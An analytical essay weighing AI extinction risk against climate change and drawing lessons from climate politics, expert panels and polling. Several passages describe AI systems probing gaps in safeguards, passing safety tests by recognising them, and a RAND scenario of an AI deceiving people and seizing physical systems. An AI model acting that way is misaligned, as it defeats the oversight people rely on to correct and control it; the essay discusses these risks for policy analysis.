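In *The Precipice* Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 1,000 from climate change. He started from a common view among AI experts that AI had an even chance of outperforming people at almost everything within the century, so his estimate implies about a 1 in 5 chance of catastrophe if that happens. He warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. Even if the AI figure were three times too high and the climate figure three times too low, the risk from AI would still be about eleven times as great. In a 2024 talk he said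 that climate risk had fallen since he wrote the book, because emissions were growing more slowly than people had feared and the highest values of climate sensitivity looked less likely. In September 2026 he told Harlan that AI was the greater risk of ending humanity, without giving a number.

Kemp finds Ord's assessment unconvincing. Ord counts as existential anything that destroys humanity's long-term potential, and Kemp replies that what counts as our potential depends on our values. If warming left 100 million people farming around the Arctic Ocean, two observers could agree on every fact about the farmers' lives and still disagree about whether humanity had lost its potential. This makes the figure of 1 in 1,000 hard to interpret, but it doesn't affect the narrower claim that AI is more likely than climate change to kill everyone.

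Leah Stokes, a professor of environmental policy at the University of California, Santa Barbara, takes the other side. In September 2026, as Harlan reports, she wrote that climate change, unlike AI, is not a hypothetical threat because it is killing people now. She cited that summer's heatwaves in Europe and a deadly ice collapse in Nepal. She is right that climate change kills people, and this is a strong reason to act at once. But she also calls the threat existential, and an existential climate catastrophe is as hypothetical as human extinction by AI. Some harm from AI has also already happened. The Spectator Australia describes a Russian drone that killed three civilians at a Ukrainian petrol station in July. People had sent it there, and an onboard chip had chosen the exact target. However, the attack is poor evidence about machines that escape human control, because people were using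 the drone as a weapon.

Stokes and Ord can both be right because they are measuring different things. Imagine two dangers in a world of 8 billion people:

| | Slow danger | Sudden danger |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths that are certain this century | 200 million | None |
| Chance of killing everyone | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Expected deaths this century | About 201 million | 80 million |

Expected deaths are the certain deaths plus 8 billion times the chance of extinction. The slow danger has two and a half times as many expected deaths, but the sudden one is a hundred times as likely to cause extinction. Someone who cares mostly about people alive today may reasonably give priority to the slow danger, while someone who thinks extinction is far worse than the deaths it involves, because there would be no later generations, will give priority to the sudden one. If the sudden danger had more than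 a 2.5 percent chance of causing extinction, it would be worse by both measures.

The ranking of the two dangers by expected deaths is less clear than either side suggests. The World Health Organization has estimated that climate change will cause about 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050, a rate that would kill 25 million people in a century. AI would match that expected toll if it had about a 1 in 320 chance of killing everyone, which is slightly below the median superforecaster's estimate. But the WHO counted only deaths from heat, malaria, diarrhoea and childhood undernutrition, and left out wars, floods and the collapse of states. A 1 percent chance that warming would kill a quarter of humanity would add another 20 million expected deaths. At Ord's figures AI would be far worse than climate change, and at Hattiangadi's its expected deaths would be negligible.

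AI looks like the greater danger to human survival, unless the chance of superhuman AI is far lower than most people who study it believe. Climate change is the more certain danger, and it may also kill more people.

The two dangers can also combine. Ord calls climate change a risk factor, because a world stressed by droughts and migration might be more likely to go to war or take chances with a new weapon. AI could also worsen climate change. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 paper by three researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, examines whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered diseases or the deliberate release of powerful greenhouse gases. The researchers judged all three immensely difficult but could not rule out extinction by AI. The AI would need to aim for extinction, gain control of physical systems such as chemical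 plants, deceive people or persuade them to help, and keep running after people were gone.

The greenhouse gas scenario would be slow and hard to hide. Sulphur hexafluoride, a gas that insulates electrical equipment, traps more than 20,000 times as much heat per tonne as carbon dioxide over a century. Even so, matching the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide would take more than 10,000 times as much sulphur hexafluoride as the world now releases in a year.

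## Whether the lessons of climate politics apply to AI

Governments have been negotiating about climate change for more than thirty years, and their mistakes are worth avoiding with AI, whichever danger is greater. Schliesser complained that people who fear AI show little interest in those mistakes, though some do. A lesson carries over under Hesse's requirement only if whatever caused the success or failure in climate politics is also present in AI.

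### Differences that matter

Nearly everyone causes some greenhouse gas emissions, whereas only a few companies can train the most advanced AI. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an August 2026 post by someone who has spent a career getting businesses to care about climate change, suggests that this might make AI the easier problem. Fewer people do have to agree, but developers keep finding cheaper ways to train a system of any given ability, so rules written for ten companies may later have to cover hundreds.

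AI also leaves less time to respond than climate change does. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compares global warming to a slow rise in AI's abilities, and says that the equivalent of a sudden leap to superintelligence would be a warming of 100 degrees in a week. That leap may never happen, but even ordinary progress in AI is fast compared with diplomacy. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) points out that the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty with binding limits on emissions, took three years to negotiate and another eight to come into force. Those eleven years are about as long as the period from OpenAI's founding in late 2015 to the end of 2026.

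*To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a 2023 post on the blog Second Thoughts, points out that clean technology is now often cheaper than the alternatives, so even people who don't care about the climate adopt it. The post says safe AI will probably never have such an advantage over unsafe AI. This is slightly too pessimistic, because customers don't want a program that hacks other companies, so some kinds of safety do sell. Narrow tools can also replace general ones for some purposes. For example, DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, which helps people design drugs, and it can't hack anything. But while solar power can give a household the same light as coal power, there is no agreed substitute for a system that can do any intellectual job.

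The climate practitioner remarks that nobody claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer. Fossil fuels have done a great deal of good, including in hospitals, but the good came from the energy and the harm from the carbon dioxide, and engineers can separate the two. The same intelligence that would let an AI find new cures might also make it dangerous. In other ways, restraint is easier with AI. The Second Thoughts post notes that red tape slows down AI, whereas in climate policy it now mostly obstructs wind farms and power lines. It also notes that AI safety measures would cost very little compared with the trillions needed to rebuild the world's energy system. That comparison leaves out the potentially large benefits people would give up by waiting for AI.

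A company that still controls every copy of a dangerous model can delete it within hours, whereas nobody can quickly remove a year's carbon dioxide emissions from the air. But if people lose control of the model, they might never get another chance to delete it.

Unlike the sea behind a sea wall, an AI system may look for gaps in its safeguards. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), set up by the UN, says in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* that today's safeguards may not work once AI agents can understand them and plan around them. A safety test may also be weaker evidence of how an AI system will behave than an inspection is of how a dam will behave in a flood, because the system may have passed only by recognising the test.

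### Decisive and accumulative risk

Some AI dangers are more like climate change than others. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI might cause an existential catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI, kills everyone or permanently damages humanity's prospects. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

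She illustrates the second hypothesis with an imaginary 2040. Forged videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids, governments watch almost everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. No AI has planned any of this. Each problem makes the others worse. For example, people who have lost their jobs and no longer trust the news are easier to manipulate. A society in that condition might not survive a shock that a healthier one would.

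Kasirzadeh calls this process of gradual decline "structurally akin" to the build-up of greenhouse gases, in which each emission seems minor. It also resembles warming in that many people contribute, the harm begins early and grows, and partial measures do some good. A sudden takeover has none of these features, so climate politics is a poor guide for people who expect one and more useful for those who expect gradual decline.

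The likeness to climate change is still incomplete. Carbon dioxide collects in one atmosphere, where anyone can measure it in parts per million, but AI's harms, such as forged videos and lost jobs, have no common unit. It is also unclear why the collapse would be permanent. Grey and Segerie, who use the same distinction to sort AI's risks to whole societies, cite the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, as a catastrophe that allowed recovery. Recovery might be impossible under the government Rönn fears, which has enough machines to do without its citizens, but that claim needs a further argument. The case that accumulative risk from AI could lead to enormous harm is more convincing than the case that it could end humanity's prospects.

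### Lessons from a climate campaigner

The first of the climate practitioner's five lessons concerns a target that was mistaken for a threshold. In Paris in 2015, governments agreed to keep warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C, and many people came to think of 1.5°C as the point where disaster would begin. Scientists had described many separate thresholds at different temperatures. The IPCC reported in 2018, for example, that coral reefs would decline by 70 to 90 percent at 1.5°C and by more than 99 percent at 2°C, a steep increase in losses but with no sudden jump at 1.5°C. When 2024 became the first calendar year above 1.5°C, campaigners had to explain that this didn't mean they had lost.

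The practitioner sees the same mistake in arguments about when AGI will arrive, and recommends looking for preparations that make sense whichever forecast is right. This is good advice, because AGI is partly a matter of definition, and people who have fixed on a date may relax if it passes quietly or give up if a company announces success. The Second Thoughts post also considers most limits on AI arbitrary, but it makes an exception for the point at which an AI could break free of human control. That would be a real threshold, and nobody knows where it is. It would be dangerous to conclude from the climate case that every AI risk grows gradually.

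Climate campaigners also neglected adaptation, because many thought that discussing it meant giving up. Al Gore called faith in it "a kind of laziness" in 1992, but he had changed his mind by 2008. Adaptation is still underfunded. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that developing countries will need at least $310 billion a year for adaptation by 2035, and that they received $26 billion in international public funds in 2023. Researchers at GovAI, a policy institute, argue that controlling what AI developers build becomes harder as their number grows, so society must also reduce the harm that AI does once it is in use. For instance, companies can fix software flaws before attackers find them, and firms that make DNA to order can check what their customers are buying.

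This lesson still applies to misuse and to most accumulative risk, despite the differences between AI and climate change. It helps much less against loss of control. Engineers can build a sea wall because they know roughly how high the water will rise, but they can't build a similar defence against an AI system that is better than they are at finding ways around it.

For years climate campaigners hoped that people who had the facts would demand action, and they also relied heavily on fear. The practitioner thinks the fear mostly produced denial and helplessness. Experiments partly support this. In a 2024 study of more than 10,000 people in 27 countries, Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues found that telling people about the scientific consensus on climate change made them slightly more worried but no more supportive of public action. The same year, Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell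 and colleagues tested eleven kinds of message on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. Gloomy messages increased sharing of climate information online the most, but reduced the effort people put into a dull task that earned money for planting trees.

AI campaigners have even less to gain from reciting facts than climate campaigners do, since experts on AI disagree far more than climate scientists. The practitioner advises them to talk about things that already worry people, such as jobs and children. But campaigners who appeal to those worries may get laws that deal only with them. Even a good law protecting children from chatbots may do nothing to keep a more capable system under control. Climate differs in this respect, because a family that buys a heat pump to save money cuts its emissions just as much as one that buys it for the planet.

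Many climate campaigners privately expected that a big enough disaster would bring action, but Hurricane Sandy in 2012, Pakistan's floods in 2022 and Europe's heatwaves in 2026 brought little. The practitioner explains this using the philosopher Roman Krznaric's argument that rapid change needs a crisis, a disruptive movement and ready ideas at the same time. The Hugging Face attack caused shock, but then people pointed out that it had happened in a test with the safeguards switched off, and news coverage moved to other subjects. The practitioner thinks the politics of AI has plenty of ideas but lacks a broad movement.

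Crises might nevertheless change AI policy more than they have changed climate policy. In 1937 an American company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous liquid, and it killed more than 100 people. Everyone knew which product and which company were to blame, and the following year Congress passed a drug safety law, using a bill that had been stuck since 1933. A storm has no single culprit, and scientists can usually say only that warming made it more likely or stronger. Investigators, by contrast, traced the Hugging Face attack to one company within weeks. Counting on a crisis to change AI policy would still be reckless, because an AI disaster large enough to make governments act might also be too large to recover from.

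The practitioner's remaining lesson is about China. For years it refused binding targets, and it contributed to the collapse of the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit. It now makes over 80 percent of the world's solar panels and installs more renewable capacity than all other countries combined, although it is still by far the largest emitter. The practitioner warns against dismissing China in AI too, and suspects that talk of an arms race suits American companies that want to avoid strict rules at home.

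The warning is fair, but the main reason for China's change on climate doesn't apply to AI. China could sell solar panels and burn less imported fuel, whereas it can't sell caution about AI in the same way. A better reason for hope is that an AI agreement would need few countries. According to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), the United States has 75 percent of the computing power of the top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 percent. The same two countries produce about 45 percent of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, so an agreement between them would cover about twice as large a share of that computing power as of those emissions.

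### A patchwork instead of a treaty

The Second Thoughts post credits most of the progress on climate to a patchwork of subsidies, efficiency standards, research grants and rebates, rather than to the price on carbon that economists have long recommended. It predicts that AI safety will depend on a similar patchwork.

Cihon and colleagues explain that a single strong treaty is hard to get because treaties seldom combine many members with strict rules. The Paris Agreement's negotiators wanted the United States to join but expected the Senate to refuse, so they replaced most legal obligations with pledges that countries review together. This allowed one American president to join without the Senate's approval and another to leave. The weaker terms applied to every member and remained after the United States left. For AI, Cihon and colleagues suggest that powerful states might accept separate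 agreements on individual issues, such as standards for testing autonomous weapons, even if they would reject a complete package.

A patchwork of separate agreements has drawbacks too. Poor countries can't afford to send experts to every meeting, and the agreements may conflict, as when the Montreal Protocol encouraged substitutes that warm the planet. But Cihon and colleagues think a badly designed central body could be worse, because it would stand in the way of a better one.

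AI already has a patchwork of rules. The UN's scientific panel counted more than 40 sets of rules and ethical guidelines and found them inconsistent and rarely tested, according to WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026). The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that Guterres, at a summit in Barbados in November 2026, asked governments to develop a common framework with independent oversight within a year. That timetable is short compared with Kyoto's. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed a separate Paris Call for AI Security. President Macron of France wants companies to accept its principles before they can sell in a market, which would work rather like the ozone treaty's limits on trade with countries that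 haven't joined.

Climate policies had an advantage over most AI rules because their benefits could outlast the policies themselves. Subsidies helped to make solar panels about 400 times cheaper than in 1975, and the panels stayed cheap after Congress cut back American subsidies in 2025. An American order of October 2023, listed in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* by Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), required AI companies to report to the government, but that duty ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Research on controlling AI would last longer because its discoveries could not be revoked.

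The benefit of a patchwork of rules also depends on how dangerous the uncovered companies are. If seven of ten equal polluters stop, emissions fall by 70 percent. If ten AI developers each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. If seven of them follow a rule that eliminates their risk, the chance drops to about 6 percent, a reduction of roughly two-thirds, which is almost as large as in the pollution example. But if each developer had a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster, the same rule would lower the total only from 99.9 percent to 87.5 percent. Some people think that anyone who builds superhuman AI will probably lose control of it. On that assumption, they are right to want a treaty that covers everyone.

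### Organised doubt

In the 1950s tobacco companies responded to evidence about lung cancer by insisting that the science was unsettled. "Doubt is our product," a tobacco executive wrote in 1969. Oil companies later used the same strategy against climate science. In his 2018 paper *Superintelligence skepticism as a political tool*, Seth Baum asked whether companies might do the same with superintelligence.

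Baum distinguished intellectual scepticism, which seeks a better understanding, from politicised scepticism, which seeks something else, such as freedom from regulation. He saw three reasons to expect politicised scepticism about AI. Large companies might have a lot of money at stake, they could exploit honest scepticism, and the uncertainty of an unprecedented technology would sustain doubt. But he found only hints of it at the time. Some researchers seemed anxious to protect their field's reputation, because exaggerated promises had led to funding cuts before. Of 45 projects to build AGI, only two dismissed the risks. Baum also noted that one writer had cited superintelligence as a reason not to worry about climate change. He replied that reducing a smaller risk still makes people safer, and that if people had already dealt with warming, they would have less need to gamble on superintelligence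 as a remedy.

His forecast has come only partly true. AI companies do lobby against regulation, but their leaders have mostly not denied the danger. They may not need to, since a company can oppose a law by saying that the law would let China win. If the climate practitioner is right about talk of an arms race, the AI industry may be promoting haste to resist regulation, much as the fossil fuel industry promoted doubt.

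Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* makes the opposite accusation, that stories about superintelligence are themselves political and draw governments' energy towards speculative future systems.

Comparisons with climate denial also need care. Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* quotes a definition of sceptics as people who doubt the scientific consensus of the AI safety community. But that community consists largely of people who were worried enough to join it, and AI researchers as a whole are much more divided. Baum's second paper recommends preventing misinformation from spreading, because people find it hard to give up false beliefs. This is sensible when a belief is known to be false, such as the belief that carbon dioxide doesn't trap heat, but someone who expects AGI to take fifty years may be right.

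### An IPCC for AI

Misinformation is easier to identify about the climate than about AI, partly because the IPCC has spent decades establishing what scientists know. In June 2026, Chatonsky, a company director who invests in AI, called for a similar body on AI that would work under the UN and report about every six months (*Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, 2026). The UN had created a scientific panel on AI ten months earlier, and the panel published its first report five days after his article.

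The IPCC, which two UN agencies set up in 1988, assesses published research and does none of its own. Its 195 member governments nominate scientists, who volunteer their time. The 2021 report on the physical science had 234 authors, cited more than 14,000 papers and drew about 78,000 review comments. Governments then go through the summary line by line with the authors until nobody objects, and the authors can refuse any wording that their evidence doesn't support. A full round of reports takes five to eight years.

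Government approval gives a report authority, because a minister can't easily reject a sentence that her own officials accepted. But it also lets governments weaken the text. In 1995 Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted any firm statement that people were changing the climate, and delegates argued at length before agreeing on a "discernible" human influence. In 2014 governments removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income from a summary, although these stayed in the full report.

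The International AI Safety Report copies the IPCC's practice of assessing other people's research. Governments asked for it at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England, and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, chairs it. The second edition, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), had more than 100 contributors. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated an adviser, but the experts had full control of the content. The British government commissioned the report and its AI Security Institute provides the staff, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report.

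The General Assembly appointed the UN panel's 40 members for three-year terms. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel publishes an annual report on non-military AI and shorter briefs in between. The UN has no power to review or approve its findings.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the wording | Authors and governments together | Experts | Experts |
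| Time between main reports | Five to eight years | About a year | About a year |
| Shorter publications | Special reports | Key Updates | Thematic briefs |
| Tells governments what to do | No | No | No |

Both AI bodies have therefore kept the IPCC's reviews of evidence and its neutrality about policy, but have dropped line-by-line approval by governments. This makes them faster, though not always fast enough. Work on the first International AI Safety Report finished on 5 December 2024. Fifteen days later OpenAI announced its o3 model, which solved over 25 percent of a set of very hard mathematics problems, compared with 2 percent for earlier models. Bengio had to add a note before the report came out in January. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, introduced the first of two Key Updates that October. The second, Bengio's *International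 AI Safety Report 2025* update on safeguards (2025), followed in November.

The UN panel's *Preliminary Report* of July 2026 covers seven subjects, from the economy to child safety, and warns that safeguards are not keeping up with AI's abilities. It found few methods for controlling highly autonomous systems, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. In September, the panel published a brief on the Hugging Face attack, about ten weeks after it happened. By comparison, the IPCC took nearly three years to produce the report on 1.5°C of warming that governments had requested.

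The panel gave up some political weight in return for this speed, because governments can more easily ignore findings they never approved. The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2. The United States, where most of the leading AI companies are, cast one of the two votes against.

Consensus reports also tend to leave out whatever experts can't agree on, and producing them faster doesn't fix this. In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres this century, but this excluded any faster flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica because scientists couldn't yet estimate it. The IPCC disclosed the exclusion, but the numbers were easier to remember than the warning. Its 2013 projection, which included some of that ice, was 26 to 82 centimetres. According to The National, Ressa told reporters that the UN panel also required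 broad agreement before including a finding. Experts disagree most about the worst dangers of AI, so a cautious report may cover them least.

The panel's brief on Hugging Face deals with this well. It separates what the attack showed from what might happen with more capable agents. It does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat uncertainty as evidence that people will stay in control.

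Even a perfect panel would often report too late. The panel warns that governments may get clear evidence only after their chance to use it has passed. Kolt and colleagues compare this to a pandemic, in which closing borders helps most before anyone knows how bad the disease is, so the case for strong measures can weaken as evidence improves. They recommend acting early and revising the rules as information arrives, an approach taken partly from climate policy. Governments adopted the UN's climate convention in 1992, three years before the IPCC said that human influence on the climate was discernible, so the IPCC's history does not support waiting until experts agree about AI.

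Access to evidence is a harder problem. Thousands of public weather stations and satellites measure the climate, and most climate scientists work for universities or governments. In contrast, a few companies hold much of the important information about AI, and most countries lack the expertise to check what these companies say. Many people who understand the technology also have links to the industry or its backers. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the UN's AI panel has close ties to donors who financed companies it has assessed. The IPCC adopted a formal policy on conflicts of interest only in 2011, twenty-three years after it was founded. By then it had wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers might vanish by 2035, and an outside review had recommended reforms. The AI panel would be wise to act sooner.

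Air-crash investigators may be a better model than the IPCC for accidents like the one at Hugging Face. The panel's members mention that aviation learned from incident reports and independent scrutiny. In October 2026 about 400 scientists, including Hinton and Bengio, called for an international body that would set standards for containing AI systems capable of hacking and keep a register of serious incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). A few days earlier, the EU's technology chief had said that existing European law was enough to deal with rogue AI. Investigators of AI accidents would need a legal right to enter a company's data centre and read its records, whereas climate scientists have never needed an oil company's permission to measure the temperature.

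## What the comparison does to public attention

A new international body for AI would take up the time of governments that still have much to do on climate change. During the UN meetings of September 2026, Harlan reported that climate advocates were competing for limited political attention, and that some feared leaders would neglect warming even as it got worse. Leah Stokes, who thinks climate change is the more tangible danger, complained that AI was absorbing everyone's interest. Even Bhattacharya and Bera opened an issue of their climate newsletter that month with AI. Harlan's article later ran in English in The Star as *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026), a headline that suggests AI has replaced climate change as the main threat.

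It is hard to tell how much of this neglect is due to AI. Harlan expected President Trump and Xi Jinping, who lead the two largest emitters, to discuss AI safety but not the climate in Washington that week. Trump calls climate change a hoax, though, so he would probably have avoided the subject anyway. President Lula of Brazil told the General Assembly that climate change had disappeared from G7 and G20 debates, according to Boston 25 News' *In their words*, but he was complaining about denialism, not AI. That same week the Assembly approved its first declaration on sea-level rise.

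AI has also become a subject within climate politics. AP reported that the environmental effects of data centres were a big topic at New York's Climate Week, where the UN climate chief, Simon Stiell, said AI leaders were "on thin ice". Reporters had counted at least 24 sessions on AI in the first week of the 2025 climate summit in Brazil, according to PBS's *Use of artificial intelligence both praised and criticized at COP30 climate talks*. Some may have replaced sessions on forests or farming, but a session on how data centres get their electricity is at least partly about the climate. The Jakarta Post's *Glimpses of hope from the UN General Assembly* (2026) welcomes this joint discussion of AI and climate, and says rules on AI should cover its effects on the climate.

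The AI business may have done more to displace climate goals than alarm about AI has. Harlan recalls that Google planned in 2020 to run on carbon-free energy by 2030, and that Microsoft promised to remove more carbon than it emitted by then. Both companies' emissions are still rising. They are building data centres because they expect AI to make money, and would do so even if nobody feared it.

### Worry and attention

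In the 1990s the psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that when they worry more about one threat they worry less about others. People expressed more doubt that climate change was real or serious after the 2008 recession, which gave the idea early support. But the recession may not have been the only cause, because in November 2009 hackers published about a thousand emails to and from climate scientists, and critics wrongly claimed that these revealed fraud.

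The Covid-19 pandemic provided a better test because it arrived suddenly and frightened almost everyone. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed 2,777 people in the UK in April 2019 and 1,858 of them again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. Answers to three of the four questions about the seriousness of climate change did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the danger to respondents and their families, the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Respondents also became very slightly more convinced that warming is real and that humans cause it.

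A third of the original sample did not reply the second time, and those who did may have cared more about such questions. School strikes and the Australian wildfires also took place in the fourteen months between the surveys, and might have raised concern while the pandemic lowered it. Evensen and colleagues think this unlikely, because people who had heard about these events changed their views no more than others did. In its worldwide poll about risk, Lloyd's Register Foundation found that over two-thirds of people saw climate change as a threat in 2019, and it got similar results in 2021 and 2023.

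Online discussion did shift away from climate change. Evensen and colleagues also examined almost 124 million tweets from the UK, and found that the share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145 percent in the year before March 2020 to 0.064 percent in the following months. Only 1.5 percent of tweets contained the word "covid", so the volume of pandemic tweets does not by itself explain the fall. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, analysed every link that Americans shared on Facebook between August 2019 and December 2020. Sharing of climate content fell by 80 percent in spring 2020, then recovered briefly during the record wildfires that autumn.

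Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, distinguish a finite pool of worry from a finite pool of attention. They found that as people's attention to Covid rose, their attention to climate change fell, but their worry about it did not. In an early version of this work, Sisco (2020) concluded that "worry begets worry", meaning that fear of one threat can spread to another. However, *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a 2025 review, calls the evidence mixed and cites some research in which worry about the climate fell during the pandemic or wars. People may also set priorities on purpose. Someone who stops thinking about air pollution during an epidemic may still be just as worried about it, and may be making a sensible choice.

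If a pandemic that shut people in their homes barely reduced their worry about the climate, news stories about AI are unlikely to have reduced it much. They could still have reduced the time people and politicians spend on the climate, and lost time can be enough to stop a bill. The US House of Representatives passed a bill to limit greenhouse gases in June 2009, but the Senate spent much of the following year on health care and banking, and its leaders gave up on a climate bill in July 2010. The recession and opposition from coal states also hurt the bill.

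AI's advantage in this competition may not last. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity*, that "we tolerate risks that we're used to but fear the new ones". Similarly, Seth Baum told Harlan that people come to think of warming as normal because it happens gradually. If AI progresses for ten years without a disaster, people may get used to it too, whether or not it has become safer.

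### Extinction and the present harms of AI

Some people who worry about AI make the same complaint about one another. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that presenting AI as either apocalypse or salvation leads people to ignore data centres and AI weapons while technology executives get rich. If she is right, talk of extinction takes attention away from AI's contribution to warming.

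*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from 2024 that tested for such distraction. The participants were 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with short introductions, either all about AI's existential risks, all about its immediate harms or all about its benefits, except for a control group that read none. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, and in the later studies also how likely these outcomes were and how much they would matter.

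People who had read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently become less concerned about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. In the first study they also rated AI 0.18 points more capable of causing these harms, although the evidence for this was weaker in the third. Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, even after reading about extinction.

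One result in the second study does look like distraction. Ratings of how much immediate harms would matter were 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale because of the extinction headlines. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses across the three studies, so three or four would probably have passed the usual test of significance by chance alone. When they corrected for this, the result narrowly failed the test, and in the third and larger study the ratings rose by 0.11, which could easily be chance. The experiments are therefore good evidence against a large distraction effect, but they don't rule out a small one.

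Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, goes further and treats her work as proof that the charge of distraction is false. But the experiments measured what people thought just after reading headlines the researchers had chosen. Outside an experiment, an editor who runs a story about extinction may have no room for one about biased hiring software, so readers never learn about the software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the results do not show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise.

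Hoes and Gilardi's findings are even less direct evidence about AI and the climate. Someone who learns that AI might escape control has a reason to distrust it in other ways, so fear of one AI harm could easily increase fear of another. But she has no similar reason to worry more about carbon dioxide. The researchers asked participants how important they considered other social issues, but the main text of their article does not report the answers.

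A rough comparison of budgets suggests that AI safety has not taken much money from climate charities. The ClimateWorks Foundation estimated that donors gave between $9.3 billion and $15.8 billion to limit climate change in 2023. The 36 AI groups on the list that Wojick cites had received almost half a billion dollars from their main funder. If all of that money had gone to the climate instead, it would have added at most about 5 percent to one year's donations. Political time is scarcer, though a single measure can cover several dangers. The US executive order on AI of October 2023 included rules on discrimination and fraud as well as reporting requirements for developers of the most powerful systems.

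### Polls that ask about both

Climate change usually ranks above AI when pollsters ask about both, but the gap depends heavily on the question. In a 2023 survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, Americans chose the most likely cause of human extinction from a list. Nuclear war came first with 42 percent, and AI came last with 4 percent, behind climate change. For its January 2026 report, the World Economic Forum asked more than 1,300 experts how severe 33 global risks would be. Extreme weather ranked fourth over the next two years and first over the next ten, while "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked thirtieth over two years and fifth over ten. Depending on the time frame chosen, a journalist could use this survey to report that experts consider AI a minor risk or one of the greatest.

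The place a survey question names can affect the answers as much as the period it names. In June 2020 Evensen and colleagues asked people whether Covid or climate change was the bigger threat to the future in the UK, in Europe and in the world. For the UK, 43 percent chose Covid and 42 percent climate change. For the world, 33 percent of the same people chose Covid and 55 percent climate change. If people were asked about danger to "you and your family", more might choose AI because they are thinking of their jobs, while more would choose climate change if asked about the planet.

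Poll answers also depend on whether people are given a list. In a 1987 paper, the sociologists Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott described asking Americans to name the country's most important problem. Only 2.4 percent mentioned energy shortages, the quality of state schools, legal abortion or pollution. When the researchers listed those four problems and invited people to name a different one if they preferred, 60 percent chose one of the four. Many people who choose AI from a pollster's list would probably not have thought of it themselves. In *AI risk communication for public mobilization* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, some of whom work for campaigning organisations, report that AI ranks low when people compare it with other public issues. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme, and jobs and children were the most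 effective.

The order of the questions can also change the answers. In 1948 American pollsters asked whether the United States should let in Communist reporters. Only 36 percent said yes when this question came first, but 73 percent did when it followed a question about letting American reporters into the Soviet Union, because people wanted to be consistent. Similarly, someone who has just told a pollster that climate warnings are exaggerated may feel bound to say the same about AI. Pollsters can deal with this by asking half the sample in one order and half in the other.

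### How much a comparison can persuade

Experiments on metaphors give some idea of how a comparison with climate change might affect people's views on AI. The 2011 experiment on crim​e that Maas describes, by Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky, is the best known, but later experiments have had mixed results. In 2014 Gerard Steen and two colleagues reported four follow-up experiments, which included a version of the text without a metaphor. It made no difference whether people read that crime was a beast, a virus or neither, although reading about crime at all made them more favourable to law enforcement. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 with new experiments in which the effect reappeared. If the effect is real, it is probably small and hard to reproduce.

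In 2017 Stephen Flusberg, Teenie Matlock and Paul Thibodeau published an experiment about climate change. About 3,000 Americans read a short article that called the effort to cut emissions a war, a race or an issue. Those who read the war version felt more urgency than those who read the race version, and said they were more willing to change their habits.

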